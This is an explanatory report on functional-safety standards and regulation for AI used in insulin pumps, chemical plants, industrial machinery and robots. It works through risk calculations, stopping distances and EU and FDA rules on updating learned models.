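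The trials are good evidence of benefit but weak evidence about rare failures. The children's trial had twice as many children in the automated group, so the rates of severe hypoglycaemia were identical. In the adults' trial, about 213 people used the automated system for 13 weeks, a total of roughly 465,000 hours. One severe case occurred in that time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 4.74 ÷ 465,000, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is at the top of the SIL 1 band.

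The comparison with SIL is rough, since severe hypoglycaemia can happen without a pump fault, and many pump faults wouldn't cause it. But it shows why a trial can't replace the engineering. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take nearly 14,000 people for 13 weeks without a single case, and people who take insulin occasionally have severe hypoglycaemia whatever device they use.

In a hospital trial presented in June 2026, patients on automated insulin delivery spent 67.7% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 40.8% for patients on injections (ADA Meeting News, 2026). Hospital patients have nurses nearby, so this result is weak evidence of how well the system works for a person asleep at home.

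Manufacturers are also trying to remove the user's remaining tasks, especially announcing meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a study of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm in which 24 adults used it for three weeks at a time, with and without meal announcements. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet tested a fully automatic system in another 24 people and plans to apply for clearance in 2027. Full automation would spare users a lot of work, but meal announcements also help detect sensor errors. When a user has announced no meal, a steep rise in glucose readings is a reason to doubt the sensor, whereas an algorithm designed for unannounced meals has to treat the same rise as food.

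### The app that drained the battery

A trial also tests only the version of the system that exists at the time. In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump with Control-IQ. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. By mid-April Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. FDA put the recall in its most serious category.

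The fault was in a phone app, not the dosing algorithm, and it affected the pump by draining its battery, a shared resource that is easy to overlook. A developer who classified such an app by looking only at its screens might well have chosen too low a software class. The pump could warn of a low battery, but the warning helped only users who noticed it in time and had a charger or another supply of insulin.

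### Equipment that has to keep running

An insulin pump that shuts down leaves its user a few hours to respond. Other equipment leaves much less time, and for some of it, stopping is the best response to a fault.

| Equipment | What happens if it stops | Suitable response to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button | Pain returns | Stop and sound an alarm |
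| Insulin pump | Ketones build up over hours | Return to the background rate if possible, and sound an alarm |
| Pump that gives noradrenaline to a patient in shock | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Keep running and call for help |
| Ventilator for a patient who can't breathe | Brain damage can begin within minutes | Keep ventilating, on battery if necessary, and sound an alarm at once |

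The pumps in the first and third rows could be identical. The safe state depends on the drug in the syringe, so a rule built into the hardware can't be right for both. An AI controller would need data identifying the drug, and someone would have to make sure that data was correct.

ISO 80601-2-12, the standard for critical-care ventilators, defines essential performance as delivering ventilation within the alarm limits the operator has set, or raising an alarm. An alarm is an acceptable alternative because intensive-care staff can reach the patient quickly and ventilate them with a hand-operated bag. The same alarm would protect a patient much less at home if the only other person were asleep two floors away.

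As with the reactor's feed valve, an action gate's refusal can be unsafe with a ventilator. If an AI proposes raising the oxygen from 40% to 60% and the gate refuses, the ventilator continues at 40%, which is better than stopping but safe only while 40% is enough for the patient. A usable design would need a time limit on the refusal and a verified controller, or a nurse, ready to take over.

### Guidance on machine learning

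The main guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning is TIR34971, published in 2023 by AAMI, the US association for medical instrumentation. It keeps the ordinary risk process and lists further hazards that a manufacturer might miss, such as training data that leave out some patients, performance that drifts after release, and doctors who trust the output too much. ISO began work on an international counterpart, ISO/TS 24971-2.

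More specific standards are still drafts. IEC 63450, on testing medical devices that use machine learning, reached the voting stage in 2026. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives 24 September as the end of the German comment period. DIN's *Medical devices* also lists IEC TS 62366-3, a committee draft on the usability of such devices, which started as a project in August.

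In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. Mirto and colleagues note that the agency has already finalized its guidance on planned changes to AI models. A later section covers plans for such changes and the EU's AI Act.

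### Language models that talk about insulin

FDA has cleared at least one insulin product that contains a language model, although a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had not authorized any device enabled by generative AI. The product, UpDoc, is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The company bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe.

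The disagreement may be about which part of UpDoc counts as the device. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan the patient's doctor has set, including a maximum dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It lists user tests and software documentation as evidence, but no clinical study. UpDoc can make certain later changes without a new application only if the dosing logic stays deterministic.

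This design removes the worst risk, that a language model invents a dose, but the model can still supply the numbers used to calculate it. Patients can report their readings by voice, and if someone says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the algorithm will work correctly but base the dose on the wrong reading. In the terms of TR 5469, the conversation is outside the dose calculation but can still affect it. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors, and the doctor's maximum dose limits the effect of the rest. FDA's conditions for future changes also require data imported from other sources to match manually entered values exactly.

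For more ambitious uses, FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), which raises questions and is explicitly not guidance. The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. Advice on adjusting background insulin would rate high even though a person still gives the injection, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

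Like a doctor's training, the proposed evaluation starts with benchmark tests, then moves to confirmation in clinical settings, then to monitoring. For agents, the benchmarks would cover planning within safe limits, recognizing tool errors, and stopping for a human decision before any irreversible action. Every insulin dose is irreversible, but a pump that adjusts delivery every five minutes can't wait for a human to approve each one. An agent that dosed insulin directly would instead need hard limits and a conventional fallback.

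FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a trial measures one frozen version months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that no trial would predict. Tandem's app is a fair example, but the company learned of the fault from injuries to users. A language model that gave bad insulin advice to thousands of people could do a lot of harm before anyone saw the pattern. The trade seems reasonable for functions that can only cause mild harm, but insulin functions would need strong evidence before release as well as monitoring. FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

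Some advocates of runtime governance would put an action gate inside the dosing device. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić imagines a monitor that blocks a risky insulin dose at 2 a.m. and alerts the clinician. The idea is sound, and existing pumps already do much of this with dose limits and automatic suspension. But the gate would still need a source of information other than the sensor that misled the algorithm, and a fallback that works while the clinician is asleep.

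## Industrial plant, machinery and robots

A chemical plant has room for several protections in a row, whereas an insulin pump has to fit all of its protections into a wearable case. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, governs how much each protection may count towards the plant's safety. Other standards cover machines and robots in factories, where people often work within arm's reach of the hazard.

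### The layers around a reactor

The ordinary control system is the first layer. At the reactor from the earlier sections, it holds the temperature at its set point and displays alarms. If control fails, an operator who sees a high-temperature alarm can close the feed by hand. If the operator doesn't, a safety instrumented system closes the feed automatically, using its own sensor, logic unit and valve. The next layer is a relief valve or bursting disc, which vents the vessel without electronics. If all of these fail, water sprays, evacuation plans and the fire brigade limit the harm.

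The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), says that a failure in the ordinary control system must not compromise the safety system, and sets out how to keep the two apart. The second edition, from 2016, keeps the same principle. If the two systems share a temperature sensor, one fault can start a runaway and also disable the protection against it, so engineers may share the sensor only if they can show that the overall risk is still acceptable. Once the safety system has closed the feed, the feed normally stays closed until somebody resets the system. Operators also normally need a way to trigger the shutdown without going through the logic unit, such as a push button wired to the valve.

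Engineers must also look for safe states that are dangerous in combination. For example, venting one vessel to the plant's flare may be safe, but venting five at once may overload it.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Many companies use layer-of-protection analysis to find out how dependable the safety instrumented system must be. The team takes one cause of an accident, estimates how often it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails. A layer counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself and doesn't depend on the cause or on the other layers.

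Suppose the reactor's temperature control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten. The company will tolerate a burst vessel from this cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 50,000 years. An earlier calculation credited the reactor's bursting disc, but here the team gives the disc no credit because it suspects that a runaway reaction could produce gas faster than the disc can vent it.

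Runaways that reach the safety system: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

Permitted probability of failure: 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻³

The safety function may therefore fail at most 2 times in 1,000 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. The single channel from the IEC 61508 section, tested yearly, failed 4.4 times in 1,000, so it would miss this target. By the same formula, the operator would have to test it about every five and a half months to meet the target.

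The assumed one-in-ten chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm is a convention. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, treats it as typical for a well-designed system and accepts one in 100 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A company that claims a failure rate lower than one in ten must treat the alarm and the operator as a safety-related system with its own SIL. A flood of alarms can also invalidate the claim, because an operator facing 200 messages may miss the important one.

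### Why a better AI controller gets little credit

IEC 61511 limits what engineers may claim for a control system that nobody has designed to functional-safety standards. When its failure is the cause of the accident, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 0.088 per year, or about once in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1. When the control system serves as a protection, they may claim a risk reduction of no more than 10, meaning that it fails at least one time in ten. (The 2003 edition required the factor to be below 10, and the 2016 edition allows exactly 10.)

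Suppose a company replaces the reactor's controller with an AI that causes a dangerous failure only once in 100 years.

| Controller | Failures per year in the calculation | Safety function may fail | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 0.1 | 2 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Better AI, not designed to the standard | 0.088 | 2.3 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Better AI, if the company could prove its rate under the standard | 0.01 | 20 in 1,000 | SIL 1 |
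| Worse AI, with a dangerous failure every year | 1 | 0.2 in 1,000 | SIL 3 |

The AI cuts the true failure rate by a factor of ten, but the permitted failure probability of the safety function hardly changes. The limit applies in only one direction, so a company with a poor AI controller must use the real, higher rate.

Ed Marszal, president of the US consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing member of the American committee for these standards, concedes that the failure-rate limit is pessimistic. If each control loop failed dangerously once a decade, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, and most plants do better than that. He defends the limit because 10⁻⁵ per hour is the edge of the SIL 1 band, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a SIL and should do the work it requires. He also argues that companies tend to control changes to ordinary loops loosely.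 For instance, a technician may leave a loop in manual mode, and hardware failure rates don't include such mistakes.

His second argument is stronger for AI, because suppliers replace their models so often. The limit has a drawback, because an excellent AI controller would reduce runaways and the plant's owner can't use that to justify a cheaper safety system. But the owner still benefits from any savings in energy and spoiled batches, which are usually the reason for buying the AI.

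Companies might also be tempted to let an AI agent respond to alarms in place of the operator. An agent running on the ordinary control system could be credited with a failure rate of one in ten at best, the same as the operator. If one AI both controlled the temperature and responded to the alarm, a single error could make both layers fail. The team would then have to remove the alarm response from the calculation, and the safety function would need to fail no more than 2 times in 10,000, which is SIL 3. An action gate on the same control system could also be credited with a failure rate of one in ten at best.

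### Three jobs for one computer

In the 2016 edition, no more than two elements of any one accident scenario may depend on the ordinary control system. Kenexis explains the rule with a fired heater, in which burning gas heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst, spilling the liquid into the flames.

The safety instrumented system responds by shutting off the gas. Restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many companies also program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow is low. A hot tube can also trigger an alarm. If the flow controller caused the low flow, the control system both caused the problem and provides the alarm and the turndown. The company may claim credit for the alarm or the turndown, but not both. The turndown would probably not qualify, because it likely uses the same flow sensor as the failed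 controller.

If a pump with its own switch had failed instead, both protections could count, for a combined risk reduction factor of 100. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support this figure when the two protections share only a processor and have separate sensors, wiring cards and outputs. The shared processor would keep the combined factor below 1,000.

The rule still applies when there is a backup computer. Control systems typically have a standby that takes over when it detects a fault in the main controller, so an undetected fault leaves the main controller in charge. An AI's bad decision is this kind of undetected fault, and a standby running the same model would probably repeat it.

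### A distillation column and a data centre

AI already controls some plants directly. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days. The controller had to keep the column's liquid at the right level and its product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so people had been adjusting the valves by hand. The engineers trained the AI on a simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the plant's control system.

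The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after about a year of use. The companies reported that it reduced steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A plant that already had good automatic control would presumably save less.

The trial provides much less evidence about safety. Even if the AI made no dangerous error in its 840 hours, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 3.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, about 360 times the rate that engineers may assume for an ordinary controller under IEC 61511. After a year without a dangerous failure, the bound would still be 34 times that rate. The column's other protections therefore have to be good enough for a controller whose failure rate nobody has measured.

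Google's data centres are a less hazardous example. In 2018 the company described an AI that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the settings for the cooling equipment, saving about 30% of energy on average. Google's engineers restricted the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The local control system checked each command against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. A later trial by DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane saved 9% and 13% at two commercial sites.

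Both systems are at usage level C in the TR 5469 scheme, outside the safety function but able to affect how often it has to act. They also worked on slow processes. A cooling system that gets a poor command will usually still be within its limits five minutes later, when the AI has another chance to correct it.

### What nine government agencies advise

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and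 a model can invent plausible but false data.

The advice is voluntary. It also leaves a lot of room for AI elsewhere in a plant, which the agencies divide into levels:

| Level | Equipment | AI uses the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and valves | A source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
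| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment problems |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, perhaps using data exported from the plant |

Maintaining a safe state at Level 1 sounds close to a safety function. The agencies have predictive models in mind for this task and name language models in their strongest warning, so the table is consistent with the warning. Still, a manufacturer couldn't use the table as evidence that a predictive model was dependable enough.

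For AI that influences control, CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer that a plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network. They also recommend that staff keep practising manual control and know how to check the AI's output against another sensor or their own senses.

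Human approval is weaker protection than it sounds. If the reactor's AI proposed a set point every five minutes, an operator would have to judge 288 proposals a day, nearly all of them fine. HSE's figure of one failure in ten applies to a clear alarm with a known response, and a person looking for one subtly wrong number in a long series would probably fail more often. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Automatic limits on the set point would give better protection, with human approval required only for unusual changes.

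### Performance levels for machinery

Most machines lack several independent layers of protection. A press or a saw may have only a guard and a switch between the worker and the dangerous parts. Two standards set reliability levels for such controls. ISO 13849, whose main part ISO revised in 2023, uses performance levels from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), up to SIL 3. Both define their levels by dangerous failures per hour, because machine safety functions often act many times a day.

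| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

ISO 13849 includes a simple method for choosing the level, based on whether the injury would be serious, whether the worker is exposed often or for long periods, and whether the worker could avoid the harm once it began. The worker at the rotating blade in the first section could lose a hand, lifts the cover many times a day and has no time to pull away, so the interlock needs level e. If the worker lifted the cover less than once a month, the interlock would need level d. It would need level a if the blade could only bruise, people rarely approached it and they could easily avoid the harm.

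As with a SIL, a low calculated failure rate is not enough. The achievable level also depends on the circuit's architecture, how many dangerous faults its diagnostics detect and its protection against common-cause failures. Under one widely used architecture, a single fault must not disable the safety function, so a designer might fit two switches to the cover and have the controller compare them.

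Companies can often use either standard. IEC 62061 covered only electrical controls until 2021, but it now also applies to other technologies, such as hydraulics. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), published in March, is the consolidated edition. It includes IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026), which is five pages long.

IEC 62061 excludes the design of complex programmable electronics, which limits its use for AI. A machine builder can follow it to connect a finished safety camera to a motor and calculate the resulting safety level, but the camera's designer has to use another standard, normally IEC 61508. If the camera recognizes hands with a neural network, the designer faces the evidence problem described earlier, and the machine builder can't solve it by choosing a different machinery standard.

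### How far a robot must stay from a person

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots and Part 2 is for those that install them. The revision states the required safety functions and their reliability more explicitly than the 2011 edition did. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. It applies the term "collaborative" to the whole application, so a workstation doesn't qualify just because the robot arm moves gently if the arm is holding a knife. The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

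One way to protect people is to slow or stop the robot before anyone can reach it. The required distance must cover how far both the person and the robot move from when the person comes into range until the robot stops. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s. A floor-level laser scanner takes 0.15 s to detect the person and signal the robot, which then takes 0.35 s to stop. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s.

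| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.35) | 0.80 |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.35 ÷ 2 | 0.18 |
| Arm reaching out above the scanner's beam | Fixed allowance | 0.85 |
| Errors in both measured positions | Fixed allowance | 0.10 |
| Total | | 2.08 |

The robot must begin stopping when the person is 2.08 m away. Halving its speed, with the same brakes, reduces this only to 1.59 m, because much of the distance comes from the person's movement and reach. If an AI camera replaced the scanner and took 0.5 s to recognize somebody, the person would keep moving during the delay, and the distance would grow by 0.91 m to almost 3 m, more than many factories have to spare.

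Detection would also need a reliability target. If the risk assessment called for performance level d, the whole function would have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A laser scanner can meet such a target by conventional methods and then serve as the safety monitor for the AI that plans the arm's movements.

The alternative is to allow contact and limit its force. The international guidance that ISO 10218 absorbed limits the force of a brief impact on the chest to 280 N. If the chest behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the energy that produces this force is 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A 5 kg mass moving at 0.8 m/s has that much energy. The guidance sets separate limits for other parts of the body. It also limits pressure, so a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit even at low force.

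### Robots that move around, and robots that can fall over

A mobile robot brings its hazards to people who may never have been trained to work near it. The American safety series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, began with a part for manufacturers in 2020 and added one for installers in 2023. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third part, R15.08-3-2026, covers the duties of the companies that use the robots every day. This fills an important gap because a factory can make a safe installation unsafe by stacking pallets where they hide people from the robot's scanner.

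A wheeled robot can simply stop, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. If a 70 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly 350 times the chest limit above. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even a small fraction would exceed the limit. A safety zone for such a robot has to include everywhere it could land.

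Balance is therefore a safety function that has to work continuously, and in many humanoids a learned controller provides it. The usual arrangement, in which an unproven AI moves the robot and a simple monitor cuts the power, no longer works. A monitor could instead command a controlled descent while the robot is still stable. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes something similar in Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, which drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it needs working motors and enough time to kneel.

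The same difficulty arises when software withdraws a robot's permission to act. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that automation teams should define approved exit states in advance. For example, a robot holding a sheet of glass above a conveyor should probably put the sheet down before stopping.

ISO is still preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which are robots that balance themselves, including those on two legs. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a guide in Robot Magazine, lists it among five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None had been published when the guide was written, though the new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, had reached final approval. The same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line and in a hotel, so a buyer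 has to define the job before deciding which standard to demand.

A test standard for legged robots appeared in 2026, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026). It covers performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that climbs stairs well is less likely to fall, but the test doesn't show what happens to someone below if it falls.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls. Fewer addressed standards, and the studies' use of the main safety standards lagged behind the technology. In the United States, the research agency NIOSH asked the public in November 2026 which hazards from humanoids matter most to workers. The request contains eight questions and proposes no rules (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Asks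 for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

### Safety components that keep learning

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique reports that changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act don't delay it. Under the regulation, makers of most machinery may assess their own products. But a notified body, an independent organization designated by an EU country, must take part in assessing safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system.

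AI in a machine falls into this category only if the learned component itself performs a safety function. A camera that stops a robot when it recognizes a person would qualify if it learned from the images it captured, but an AI that plans the robot's path would not if a conventional scanner stopped the robot. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as technical ones, to keep AI out of the safety function.

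The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A component that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits. It is arguable whether a model that learned only during development also does, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body before finishing the design.

A machine whose control system has self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in the way the manufacturer intended.

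A robot might use a person-detecting camera that adapts to each factory's lighting. The camera's maker could use a separate, conventional limit to keep the robot within a marked area, store the images behind each decision to stop or continue, and let the owner restore the original model. The risk assessment would be harder, because after six months in a bakery full of flour dust, the camera might have learned to ignore pale shapes, including a worker in white overalls. TR 5469 assumes that a model stops learning before it enters service, so it offers no method for showing that such a change can't happen. The maker could have the camera propose changes and release them only after fresh tests, but then the camera would no longer be adapting by itself.

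## Which standards the law makes binding, and what happens when the model changes

The maker of a camera that stops a robot has to know which standards it is legally expected to follow and whether it needs permission to release a retrained model. The answers differ between cars, medical devices and industrial plant.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

EU product law usually sets broad safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the next steps for AI: the Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, submits a reference for the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called presumption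 of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then make its own case that the product complies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that these "harmonised" standards form part of EU law.

Medical devices and machinery follow this route. The presumption applies to a particular edition of a standard, so manufacturers have to check the list for changes. A June 2026 decision updated the list for medical devices. DQS, a certification company, advises manufacturers to plan for new tests and labels when the Commission is about to withdraw an older reference.

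In the United States, FDA recognizes consensus standards for medical devices. A manufacturer can declare that it follows a recognized standard and then submit less test data on the points it covers. FDA still decides whether the device is safe and effective, because a declaration about electrical safety, for example, is not evidence that a dosing algorithm helps patients. However, manufacturers must follow ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, because FDA's regulation has incorporated it since February 2026.

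Cars sold in the EU need type approval, and UN and EU regulations set the binding requirements. A regulation can make a standard influential without requiring anyone to follow it. For example, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the people who assess the system to be competent in ISO 26262, so a car maker that ignored the standard would still have to convince assessors who know it.

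The law covers a chemical plant's safety system mostly through the operator's general duty to run the plant safely. US workplace safety rules require operators of hazardous processes to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The US regulator accepted the American forerunner of IEC 61511 as one such practice in 2000, and the British regulator, HSE, uses IEC 61511 as a benchmark.

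After an accident, a court may treat any of these standards as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, though following one doesn't guarantee a successful defence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that advice, a manufacturer shouldn't ignore a relevant specification just because it is still a draft.

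| System | Main route in the EU | Main route in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Type approval | Federal vehicle standards, with ISO 26262 mainly as evidence in court |
| Insulin pump | Presumption of conformity | FDA recognition |
| Factory robot | Presumption of conformity | Employers' safety duties and evidence in court |
| Reactor's safety system | Operator's duty, with IEC 61511 as good practice | Operator's duty, with IEC 61511 as good practice |

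### When the AI Act treats a component as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must be assessed by an outside body under one of the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act as part of a simplification package. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) narrows the term "safety component". AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience or performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that optimized an insulin pump's battery use would still be a safety component if a fault in it could drain the battery and stop the insulin, as Tandem's phone app did.

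Annex I has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Section B includes cars, trains and aircraft, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's law. Cars already need an authority's approval before sale, under detailed rules that many countries negotiate through the UN, so a second approval system could duplicate or contradict the first.

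Machinery used to be in Section A with medical devices, but the amendment moved it to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Learned models in the same factory can fall under different sections. A model that stops a robot when people are near comes under machinery law. A model that closes a feed valve to protect a pressure vessel could count as a safety accessory under pressure-equipment law, which is still in Section A. The AI Act would then apply to it directly.

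Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognize a colleague, and that keeps no record that could show why. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving safety components partly address this, but they may not cover a braking model that stopped learning before sale, so the concern seems justified for the most common kind of model. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

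The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and the Commission must consider the AI requirements when it writes new vehicle rules |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where a Section A law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply |
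| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the separate list of uses in Annex III, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for the bodies that assess Section A products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in Section A products (originally August 2027), and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

### One harmonised standard so far

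CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) announced the first standard written to support the AI Act. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies with high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

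A pump maker can use EN 18286 to organize its documentation and control changes, but following the standard doesn't show that a glucose model is accurate. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies links the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the technical requirements. CEN-CENELEC describes standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity as still part of the wider programme. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the AI committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Some of the published documents are technical reports.

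The gap can prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of high-risk AI may do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or official common specifications for all the technical requirements.

Private bodies write these standards, so it matters who takes part. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

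### Retraining an insulin pump's model

FDA lets a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device obtain approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a pump has a learned model that predicts low blood sugar and pauses the insulin (the numbers below are invented). The plan would have three parts:

- The description of modifications states that the company may retrain the model on more data from the same sensor. The inputs, the patients and the model's task stay the same.
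- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release. A new model must catch at least 90% of 2,000 low-sugar episodes that it has never seen, and at least 87% in every age group. It may pause insulin unnecessarily no more than once every two days.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of these changes. More pauses could mean more high blood sugar, for example, so the protocol limits unnecessary pauses.

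The retrained model catches 1,860 of the 2,000 episodes (93%) and meets the limit on unnecessary pauses. But it catches only 172 of the 200 episodes in children (86%), which fails one criterion, so the company can't release it under the plan.

With only 200 episodes, the children's figure could be off by about five percentage points either way, so the shortfall may be chance. But if the company kept retraining and testing on the same 200 episodes until a version passed, a pass would soon be very weak evidence that the model works well for children. The company needs fresh data from children. Once a version passes, the company can release it without another FDA submission.

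Adding heart-rate data from a watch would give the model a new input, which the plan doesn't cover. The company would probably need a new submission, even if the data made the model much better.

### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for vehicles, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage updates, which is valid for up to three years. It must record which software each vehicle runs, protect updates against tampering, and check that each update is compatible with the vehicle. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

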